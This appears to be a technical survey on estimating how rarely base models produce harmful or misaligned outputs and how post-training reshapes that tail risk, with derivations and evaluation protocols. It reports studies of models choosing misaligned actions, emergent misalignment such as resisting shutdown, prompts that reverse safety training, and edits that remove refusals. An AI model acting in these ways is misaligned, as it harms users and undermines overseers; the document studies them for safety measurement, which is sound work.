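In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how often base models choose misaligned actions, a different kind of harm from toxicity. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on 4,174 scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts about AI safety. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals.

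A typical prompt began with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", described the situation, listed an aligned and a misaligned action as options A and B, and ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token would be a letter. Tice and colleagues used four wordings and both orders of the options, giving eight versions of each question.

On questions drawn from articles, the base model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a base model trained without most text about AI, and 9% for one whose training data included about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the 45% might reflect confusion more than a tendency toward misalignment. The 9% is harder to explain by confusion. The models' midtraining also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice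 questions, so other base models might handle the format less well.

These rates estimate the probability of a misaligned choice given an AI speaker and two options. Tice and colleagues similarly define a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of behavior it draws from when conditioned to act as a particular persona.

They report averages, but the format also suits tail estimates, which Jones and colleagues made with similar questions. A single pass through the model gives the exact probability of each letter, without sampling or a judge. One should average over the two answer orders before looking for the riskiest question. Otherwise, a model that chooses A 90% of the time regardless of content would appear to have a risk of 0.9 on every question when the harmful answer is listed as A. The weakness of this format is that choosing a letter is very different from carrying out the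 action.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, scored written answers instead. They gave pretrained models questions in a "Question: ..., Answer:" format, including 320 from a harmfulness benchmark and 1,414 of the kind users commonly ask. They sampled 50 or 100 answers per question at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, and GPT models rated each answer's harmlessness from 0 to 100. With so few samples, a question that produced no harmful answers could still have a 3% to 6% chance of producing one each time it is asked.

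The judge was told that gibberish and unhelpful answers are not harmful in themselves. This is reasonable, but it makes a base model that is bad at answering look safe. If a model answers 20% of the time and 5% of its answers are harmful, its prompt risk is 1%. Training it to answer every time would raise the risk to 5%, even if the same share of its answers were harmful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models don't follow instructions well, and suggest first training them to follow instructions without safety training. That would make the comparison cleaner, but the model would no longer be a base model.

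### When false alarms outnumber harmful outputs

Written answers need a judge, and at low rates even a good judge makes more false accusations than correct ones. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true rate of harm is p, the flagged rate is

q = s · p + f · (1 − p).

Suppose s is 0.9, f is 0.001 and p is 0.00001. A million outputs then contain 10 harmful ones, and the judge flags nine of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. The flagged rate is about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than 1% of the flags are correct.

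*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the equation for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The correction is right in principle but of no use here. Even if s and f are known exactly, the number of flags in a million outputs varies by about 32 from one test to another, and only nine of those flags are true. In practice, f is also uncertain. If f is really 0.0009 and the tester uses 0.001, the estimate is too low by about 11 times the true rate, which makes it negative. Measuring f with a standard error even as large as p would take about 10 million outputs that people had confirmed as harmless.

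Actual calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 negative examples to check a classifier that looks for similar comments in paper reviews. The classifier wrongly flagged three of them, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of a set, the corrected estimate was zero.

A judge with low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an AI system for handling transactions. In one test the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate.

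After Welbl and colleagues had strongly reduced toxicity in their base model, human raters often disagreed with the classifier's high scores. The formula predicts this, because lowering p removes true flags but leaves most of the false ones.

Judge errors can distort a tail estimate even more than an average, because false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly over prompts. If a prompt leads to harmless quotations from a historical speech and the judge flags 30% of them, that prompt may appear the riskiest in the set. Taking the highest measured risk therefore tends to select prompts on which the judge is often wrong.

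The same errors can create a false difference between a base model and its assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates for another model requires those rates to be the same on both models. This assumption is doubtful here because a base model writes more quotation and fiction. If f is 0.005 on the base model's text and 0.001 on the assistant's, post-training will appear to reduce the rate of harm by 0.4 percentage points even if the true rate is unchanged.

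### A second check of the flagged outputs

A stricter check of the flagged outputs helps a great deal. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the truly harmful outputs and 1% of the false alarms:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the judge | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 8 | about 10 |

The flagged rate falls from 100 times to about twice the true rate. But this assumes that the second check rejects nearly all of the first judge's false alarms, and two similar models may wrongly flag the same outputs. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms, about 200 would remain.

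People could read all of the roughly 1,009 flagged outputs. If they made no mistakes, they would confirm nine as harmful, which gives a 95% interval of about four to 17 harmful outputs per million. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 corrects for the one harmful output it missed. Sensitivity is hard to measure on ordinary outputs because a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones would almost certainly contain no harmful output. Researchers can instead test the judge on harmful outputs from a less safe model, although those may be easier to recognize.

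### Why a proposal model does not remove the error

Importance sampling makes harmful outputs common, but it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. The estimator that Angell and colleagues use adds up the weights of the responses that the judge flags, so with enough samples it converges on the flagged rate q rather than the true rate p.

Suppose the same judge scores responses to a prompt with a true risk of 0.00001, and the proposal model is harmful half the time. Suppose also that all harmful responses have equal weights, as do all harmless ones. In 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.00002. The other 250 are harmless, each with a weight of about 2, because the target model produces harmless responses about twice as often as the proposal model does. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.004, which is 400 times the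 true risk.

About 22% of tests contain at least one such mistake. In the other 78%, the estimate is close to 0.000009, which is nearly right. The estimate averages about 0.001 over many tests, the same as the flagged rate from naive sampling.

A proposal model does make the error easier to correct. The judge flags about 225 responses in this example, nearly all of them harmful, so a person can read them all and remove any false alarms. The estimate would then be only 10% too low, because the judge missed some harmful responses.

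### A measurement protocol

The following protocol measures a base model and can be repeated on the assistant trained from it. The sample sizes are examples.

1. Draw 1,000 requests at random from one clearly described source, and use the same requests for both models. Record which requests are rewordings of one another, since rewording alone can change the risk by orders of magnitude.
2. Put each request into a dialogue template that introduces the speaker as an AI assistant. Use four wordings of the template and average the risk over them. Measure plain continuation separately. Test the assistant both with this template and with its own chat format, to separate the effect of the format from that of post-training.
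3. Sample at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens. Stop at a fixed length or when the model starts writing the user's next message, and remove any unfinished sentence at the end.
4. Write down what counts as harm, including whether quotation and fiction count. Use a judge with public weights, record its version and instructions, and show it the whole prompt. Have people check every flagged output without knowing which model wrote it, and measure the judge's error rates separately on each model's text.
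5. Sample 100 responses per request. With a false-positive rate of 0.001, the resulting 100,000 outputs produce only about 100 false alarms for people to read. Where no harm is confirmed, draw 500 responses from a proposal model and check the flagged ones too.
6. Report the average rate, the highest prompt risks, and the share of outputs that answered the request, each with an interval.

The proposal in step 5 may have to differ from the one used for assistants, because steering a model away from refusal might do little if it hasn't been trained to refuse. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to build an unsafe model. For a base model, the proposal could be the same model with a passage added to the prompt that makes a harmful answer more likely. The weight is then the response's probability after the original prompt divided by its probability after the longer one.

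The intervals for a single request's rate and for the average rate need different methods. If a request produces no harmful response in 100 samples, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 3% for its rate. For the average rate, one can resample whole requests with replacement many times, keeping rewordings of the same request together, and recompute the average each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled papers this way, and also redrew the classifier's error rates each time so that the interval included their uncertainty.

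Resampling doesn't work for the worst-prompt risk, because no resample can contain a request riskier than the riskiest one already measured. Drawing 1,000 fresh responses to each of the ten requests with the highest estimates removes the bias from selecting them for those estimates. If 30 of a request's 1,000 fresh responses are harmful, its risk is about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%.

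## How post-training changes the probability of rare behavior

A base model's prompt risk, p₀, helps predict the finished model's risk, p₁, only if post-training changes risk in a regular way. For an idealized form of reinforcement learning, an exact formula relates p₁ to p₀ and shows when the base model's riskiest prompts should remain the riskiest. Real training departs from this formula in several ways, each of which makes forecasts less reliable.

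### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores each response, and the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without this penalty, the optimal model would write only the highest-scoring response.

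For a fixed prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, π(y) the probability under the model being trained, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses from π. A smaller β permits larger changes. The best possible model multiplies each old probability by an exponential function of the reward and then rescales:

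π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole course of action instead of a single response.

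Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. For example, if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum is the starting model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Training can then go wrong because the reward defines the wrong target or because the trained model fails to reach it.

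The formula holds for any starting model, but π₀ is a base model only when developers skip supervised fine-tuning, as they did for one of the three Olmo 3 models.

### The odds of a harmful response

Let A_harm be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the starting model's harmful responses to the prompt, and A_safe the same average over its harmless ones. Adding up π*(y) over each group gives

p₁ = p₀ · A_harm / Z and 1 − p₁ = (1 − p₀) · A_safe / Z.

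Dividing one by the other removes Z:

p₁/(1 − p₁) = R · p₀/(1 − p₀), where R = A_harm / A_safe.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of harm by R. Suppose a harmful behavior has a probability of 0.00001 before training and earns one more unit of reward than everything else, and β is 0.1. Then R is e^10, or about 22,000, and the odds rise from 0.00001 to 0.22, which is a probability of about 18%. If the behavior instead earns one unit less, its probability falls by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly one in two billion.

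R is a ratio of averages of exponentials, so a few high-scoring responses can dominate it. Suppose that the reward model penalizes 99% of the harmful responses by one unit but wrongly scores the other 1% as harmless. R is then about 0.01, and the risk falls by a factor of 100 instead of 22,000. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from the responses that were wrongly scored. If the judge used for testing makes similar errors, it will miss that harm too.

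*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that reward errors affect the result exponentially, and that a smaller β increases their effect. Averaging several reward models helps if their errors cancel out, but not if they all make the same errors.

They also show how to predict the effect of optimal training without training the model. The change in the average of any quantity equals its covariance with exp(r(y)/β)/Z under the starting model. If the quantity is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, this covariance is p₁ − p₀, which agrees with the odds formula. In their experiments, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in reward, though small values of β required more.

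That sample size is far too small for rare harm. In the example where p₀ is 0.00001, 1,000 samples have a 99% chance of containing no harmful response, which would make the predicted p₁ zero. If they contain one, the predicted p₁ is 96%, while the true value is 18%. Importance sampling could help, because a proposal model would supply the harmful responses needed to estimate both p₀ and A_harm.

### When the base model's ranking survives

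If R is the same for every prompt, training multiplies all the odds by the same constant and doesn't change the ranking of prompts. The ranking of two base models that go through the same training also stays the same if R is the same for both. If R varies between prompts, a prompt A that is riskier than prompt B in the base model stays riskier after training only if A's base-model odds divided by B's are greater than B's R divided by A's.

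A small difference in reward can outweigh a large difference in base risk. Suppose two prompts have base risks of 0.001 and 0.000001, and β is 0.1. If the reward model penalizes harm by one unit on the first prompt but by only 0.2 on the second, the second is three times as risky as the first after training. Developers may also concentrate safety training on the requests that look most dangerous. R would then be lowest where p₀ is highest, which would narrow the differences in risk between prompts or even reverse their ranking.

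R also depends on what else the base model might write. Suppose a refusal has reward 1, a harmful answer 0 and an irrelevant continuation −1, and the base model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. If it refuses once in 1,000 tries and otherwise writes irrelevant continuations, optimal training at β = 0.1 reduces the probability of harm to about 0.05%. If it refuses only once in a million tries, training raises that probability to 31%, because it suppresses the irrelevant continuations and there are few refusals to replace them. A base model's probability of refusing can therefore matter as much as its probability of harm.

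Where R is constant and small, the formula implies that tail estimates predict risk after training better than averages do. Suppose that base model C has a 50% risk on every prompt, while D has a 99.99% risk on half of them and a 0.01% risk on the rest. Both average 50%. If training divides all the odds by 22,000, C's average falls to about 0.005%, but D's falls only to about 16%, and its risk on its worst prompts is still about 31%.

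In this example, the important difference is between risks close to 1, such as 0.99 and 0.9999. A hundred samples are too few to distinguish these reliably, because harmless responses are now the rare event. A tail estimate meant to forecast the effect of safety training should therefore measure how rarely the base model responds harmlessly to its worst prompts, as well as how often it responds harmfully to the others.

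### Limits on how far a rare behavior can rise

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model: draw N responses and return the one with the highest score. The result can be harmful only if at least one of the N responses is, so

p₁ ≤ 1 − (1 − p₀)^N ≤ N · p₀.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and keeps the one a reward model ranks highest. With N = 1,000, it can raise the probability of a behavior from 0.001% to at most about 1%, which happens if the reward model always ranks that behavior first. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact distribution of the selected response, which implies that no single response becomes more than N times as likely. They also show that the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

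For other training methods, one can measure the KL divergence K between the trained and the starting model on a prompt. Sorting responses into just two groups, harmful and harmless, can't increase the divergence, so

p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ K.

The terms p₁ ln p₁ + (1 − p₁) ln(1 − p₁) can't be lower than −ln 2, and the term that contains 1 − p₀ can't be negative. Rearranging gives

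p₁ ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p₀).

With a p₀ of 0.000001 and a K of 5, the limit is about 0.41. It depends only weakly on p₀. If the behavior is 1,000 times rarer, the limit is still 0.27. Evidence that a behavior is extremely rare in the base model therefore gives little assurance that it will stay rare if training rewards it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a related bound for coverage, which concerns how much probability a model gives to good responses before further training.

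The bound is hard to apply to the worst prompt because developers usually track the divergence averaged over prompts, and an average of 5 could include a value of 500 on one prompt in 1,000. Divergence also adds up over tokens. An average of 0.05 per token comes to 25 over a 500-token response, which is enough to raise the probability of a behavior from one in 70 billion to near certainty.

An explicit penalty doesn't guarantee a small K either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. Some recipes have no penalty. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that clipping the change in each token's probability, a common training technique, still limits the divergence of each update. But thousands of small updates can add up to a large change.

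### Why a predictive base model may leave room for harm

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty is less protective when the starting model predicts human behavior. They analyze an ideal Bayesian predictor trained on the actions of trustworthy people. When something happens for the first time, the predictor gives some probability to these people now following a simple new rule, even if they never would, because that rule would have made all the same predictions so far.

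Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. If describing the new rule takes 20 extra bits, the predictor gives it a weight of at least about one in a million, relative to the explanation that it modifies. Making the agent follow the rule then requires a divergence of at most about 14 nats from the predictor. In the theorem, this bound does not depend directly on how much behavior the predictor has seen. More data only makes events that are both simple and new harder to find, and this effect grows extremely slowly.

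The ideal predictor is uncomputable, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure precisely. They fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for departing from the base model Mixtral-8x7B, and found that the agent exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviors. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. The argument implies that a base model can have a nonzero risk of a behavior that never appears in its training text.

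### Training that does not follow the formula

Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that it minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, from the training examples to the model. With unlimited data and training, the model would reproduce the distribution of the examples, and p₀ would have no effect.

Real fine-tuning stops well short of that, and the tail has almost no direct effect on the training loss. If every training example is harmless and the model still gives harmful responses a total probability of 0.00001, reducing that probability to zero would lower the loss by only about 0.00001 per response. The probability of rare responses after fine-tuning therefore depends mostly on how the model generalizes from the common ones.

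Another common method is to sample responses and fine-tune on the successful ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that this training is conservative when done exactly. It multiplies each response's probability by its chance of success divided by the average chance, with no exponential. If 10% of all samples pass the filter, no response can become more than 10 times as likely in one round. A harmful behavior that always passes would rise from 0.001% to 0.01%, not to 18%. The factors multiply across rounds, however, so the change is exponential again after many rounds.

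Reinforcement learning may also stop far from its optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on a safety task with Zephyr-7B, which they call a "base model" although it had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on chat data. Best-of-N selection, with N up to 10,000, came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, achieved only a fraction of that gain at the same divergence, even in the best run from an extensive search over settings. The models they produced therefore did not match the reweighted distribution π*, so a forecast of rare harm from the formula could have been too high or too low.

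The probability of a rare behavior is especially likely to be far from its theoretical optimum, because the reward can directly affect only responses the model produces. If training samples 80 responses to a prompt, a behavior with a probability of 0.00001 per response has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing. Across 10,000 such prompts, it would appear about eight times. Whether those cases change the risk on the other prompts again depends on how training generalizes. Penalties are limited in the same way, because training penalizes a harmful behavior less often as it becomes rarer, and its probability may level off well above the theoretical optimum.

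### Behavior that new training data creates

Exponential reweighting can't produce a behavior that has zero probability under the base model, and the range of rewards limits how much it can change the probability of a very rare one. Supervised training has no such limit. If a base model gives each token of a particular 50-token passage a probability of 1% on average, it gives the whole passage a probability of about 10^−100. Yet fine-tuning on enough copies can teach the model to write the passage whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, which no tail estimate on the base model would have predicted.

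Post-training can make a harmful behavior more likely even when the training data does not contain that behavior. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave more broadly. In Aranguri and McGrath's test, training on medical advice that was partly bad led to harmful answers about a marriage. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) studies eight target behaviors, including resisting shutdown and suggesting drunk driving in reply to an ordinary question about a commute.

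A forecast can partly account for such effects if it uses the planned training data along with the base model. If the developer changes the data later, the forecast no longer applies.

### How prompts can reverse a reduction in risk

Lowering the probability of a behavior doesn't prevent an attacker from raising it again with a prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyze this with a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. They write a model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

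P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

Each sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The ill-behaved component has a weight α above zero.
- Its average score stays below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- Each additional sentence drawn from it provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence d that the text comes from P₋ rather than P₊. (Wolf and colleagues call this amount β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.)

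A prompt s then changes the odds of the ill-behaved component from α/(1 − α) to

α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by about e^d. According to the theorem, some prompt of (1/d) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. This length depends on α only through its logarithm. Reducing α by a factor of 22,000 adds 10/d sentences, which is two sentences if d is 5 and half a sentence if d is 20. Best-of-N selection adds (ln N)/d sentences.

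Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, a post-trained assistant. They fine-tuned a copy on statements that express a bad trait, such as disagreeableness, and used the copy's text to prompt the original model. From their fit, they predicted that about three sentences would overcome the original model's good behavior, and they observed a similar number.

Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on a model that had only been pretrained and estimated that d was about five times smaller. From this, they conjecture that post-training may lower α but also make bad behavior easier to pick out with a prompt. If post-training reduced α from 0.01 to 0.00000001 and raised d from 4 to 20, an attacker would need about one sentence both before and after, ignoring the smaller terms.

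Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but it is a much stronger assumption that one component behaves badly after every possible prompt and never becomes hard to distinguish from the rest. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so the experiments used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in for P₋. The scores also apply to single sentences, and a disagreeable sentence is much easier to produce than correct instructions for a weapon.

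The theorem also does not show how often people send dangerous prompts in ordinary use, only that such prompts exist. A filter could block a prompt made up of several sentences of bad text. The theorem treats every model with a positive α as vulnerable, so models differ in the length of the prompt that an attacker needs.

### Suppression or removal

Safety training could suppress a behavior by making it less likely, or remove it so that the model can no longer produce it. The exponential formula predicts suppression, because a finite penalty never reduces a positive probability to zero. The base model's risk may still help predict the risk after training if training only suppresses the behavior in practice, but if training removes it, p₁ is zero whatever p₀ was.

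Most of the evidence suggests that post-training suppresses harmful behavior without removing the model's ability to produce it. The safety-trained models that Angell and colleagues tested still complied occasionally with requests that they almost always refused. Direct edits to a model can also undo refusals. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 9B on 20 harmful requests. The finished model complied 5% of the time, while a copy edited to remove its tendency to refuse complied every time. The edited copy still had the ability to comply, but this result doesn't show how likely the unedited model is to do so. Compliance also doesn't establish that the answers would be accurate enough to cause harm.

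*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a similar pattern for sensitive cultural questions, which are not requests for harmful help. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, the extra refusals on sensitive questions increased from supervised fine-tuning to direct preference optimization, and again after reinforcement learning. On some questions that a model refused, its internal scores for the possible answers still matched data from human respondents, so training had changed whether the model answered without erasing the underlying information.

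Suppression can still last through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first on safety and then on helpfulness. The second stage made the agents somewhat less safe, but most of the safety gain remained. When safety training came second, it almost entirely overrode the earlier helpfulness training. If each stage had reached the optimum of a fixed reward with a KL penalty relative to the model before it, the order would have made no difference, because the exponential factors multiply to the same result in either order. A forecast from the base model may therefore need to account for the order of the training stages as well as their rewards.

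## Evidence from capabilities: rare successes before training and performance after it

The studies that come closest to comparing a tail measure with an average as predictors across a training stage concern useful abilities, such as solving math problems. Several research groups have measured how often a model succeeds in a single attempt, and how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts, before reinforcement learning, and then measured its score afterward. Most of them started from fine-tuned models or finished assistants, so their results are only indirect evidence about forecasts from a base model.

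### Success in one attempt and in many

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the mean of this probability over the problems, so its pass@1 is its average success rate.

To estimate pass@k, one draws n responses to a problem, with n at least k, and counts the c correct ones. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, use the standard unbiased estimator:

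pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n responses, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain no correct response. Any k of the n responses are a fair sample of size k, so the share of choices with at least one correct response equals pass@k on average. If one response in 256 is correct, this estimate of pass@64 is 64/256, or 25%, while the simpler formula gives 22%.

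Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. At k = 64, the first model's pass@k is 99.9% and the second's is still 10%.

This difference matters for an algorithm such as GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response gets the same score, none is reinforced. With groups of eight, the model that solves each problem 10% of the time gets both right and wrong answers in 57% of its groups. The other model never gets both, so it learns nothing, although its average success rate is the same.

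If "success" means a harmful response, pass@k is the share of prompts that give at least one harmful response in k samples. Angell and colleagues measured this for k = 10,000. Pass@k is a tail measure over outputs, averaged over prompts, and it can rank models in the opposite order from worst-prompt risk. In the example, the model with the higher pass@64 has a worst-prompt risk of 10%, while the other model's is 100%. Evidence that pass@64 forecasts better than pass@1 therefore doesn't show that worst-prompt risk would also forecast better.

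### Coverage and cross-entropy

Chen and colleagues give a more general measure of rare successes. Let π be a reference distribution that produces good responses, and π̂ the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = Pr( π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ),

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from π. This is the share of the reference's responses that the model is at least N times less likely to write, so a lower value means better coverage. For example, if the reference always writes one particular correct answer to each problem, and the model's probability of writing it is 1/64 or less on a fifth of the problems, then Cov_64 is 20%.

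The KL divergence from π to π̂ is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio. Coverage measures how often that logarithm exceeds ln N, so it describes the tail of the distribution rather than its average. Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimizes, equals the KL divergence plus a constant that is the same for every model.

Chen and colleagues claim that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for both best-of-N selection and post-training to succeed. Their proofs concern best-of-N selection, where the success rate with on the order of N samples falls short of the reference's by about Cov_N. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

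Cross-entropy can mislead because it adds up over tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL/ln(N/e). For a 400-token response with a total KL divergence of 20, this bound guarantees a Cov_N below 10% only if N is at least about 10^87. The model's actual coverage may be far better than the bound guarantees.

They also give the example of an outcome that has a probability of one in 1,000 and happens not to occur in the training data. The model that fits the data best gives it zero probability. This makes the divergence, which is an average, infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N. That loss is negligible for a useful skill, but when predicting harm, the missing outcome might be the one that matters.

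In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage did better for large N. When Chen and colleagues made the sequences longer, the final divergence grew in proportion to their length, but coverage did not. These experiments compared each checkpoint's coverage with its own pass@N, so they don't test whether coverage predicts the results of reinforcement learning. Calculating coverage also requires the reference's exact probabilities, which are usually unknown, while pass@k needs only samples and a way to check them.

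### Forecasting the result of reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues tested such a forecast. They started from two finished assistants, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, and fine-tuned many copies of each on worked solutions to math problems. They measured the copies after this supervised fine-tuning, then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The outcome was mean pass@1 on seven math benchmarks. Across their experiments, they trained hundreds of models, with at least four reinforcement learning runs per recipe, and reported each recipe's best result.

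A high score after fine-tuning often did not predict a high score after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same fine-tuning examples up to four times kept raising the Mistral model's score before reinforcement learning, but its score afterward stopped improving after two repetitions. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly before reinforcement learning, but led to lower final scores than fine-tuning on a random selection.

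Kang and colleagues compared pass@1, pass@64 (estimated from 256 samples) and the loss on held-out worked solutions as forecasts of the final score. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each forecast and the final score. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | What varied in fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
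| Llama | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Mistral | Choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Pass@64 ranked the models better than pass@1 in every row. It also predicted their final scores more accurately. When the choice of examples varied, pass@64 explained 92% of the variation in final scores for Llama and 98% for Mistral on models left out of the fit, compared with 58% and 73% for pass@1.

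Although held-out loss is an average, it explained about 79% of the variation for Mistral with varying numbers of examples and repetitions, compared with 57% for pass@64 and 29% for pass@1. The first two figures have standard errors of around 30 points. The loss averages the logarithms of probabilities, so improbable responses count heavily. A correct solution with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum, while one with a probability of a half adds 0.7. This makes the loss more sensitive to rare successes than the mean success rate is. However, held-out loss can't fairly compare models fine-tuned on different kinds of data.

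These are the strongest results in favor of a tail measure, but each correlation covers variants of a single starting model. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-base, but they report those results only as an illustration because its variants all reached similar final scores. Moreover, pass@64 predicted the average success rate after training, not the tail.

### Equal pass@64, different results

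Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, found starting models that pass@64 does not distinguish. They gave Qwen3-8B the same reinforcement learning either directly or after preparation with a larger teacher model. They call Qwen3-8B "Base" but don't say that it has only been pretrained. The preparation was either supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions or on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at each step.

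Before reinforcement learning, the unprepared model and the distilled one had nearly the same pass@1 (18.4% and 19.3%) and pass@64 (80.4% and 80.0%). Afterward, their average scores on eight benchmarks were 51.9 and 59.2, and the distilled model led on all eight. The fine-tuned model had the highest benchmark average of the three before reinforcement learning, at 37.8, but the lowest afterward, at 47.5.

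A second comparison used models that also process images. Dong and colleagues distilled the same student twice, changing only the direction of the KL divergence in the training objective. Both versions had a pass@64 of 92.68%, but their final scores were 63.0 and 64.9.

Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation brings the student closer to the teacher's whole distribution while preserving several plausible continuations, which reinforcement learning can then refine. Consistent with this explanation, the distilled model in the text experiment was more uncertain than the fine-tuned one at words associated with reasoning. They present the explanation as a hypothesis because they didn't vary closeness and uncertainty separately.

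The mismatch might arise partly because pass@64 was measured on 1,024 problems from the pool used for reinforcement learning, while the final scores came from other benchmarks. Still, a seven-point gap between models with equal pass@64 is hard to explain if pass@64 fully captures a model's potential. Kang and colleagues compared variants of one preparation method, whereas Dong and colleagues compared different methods, so pass@64 may predict final performance well only among models prepared with the same method.

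### Starting from pretraining checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO directly to checkpoints saved along the way. The base checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts included eight worked examples. For the checkpoint with only four billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school math problems from about 2% to about 18%.

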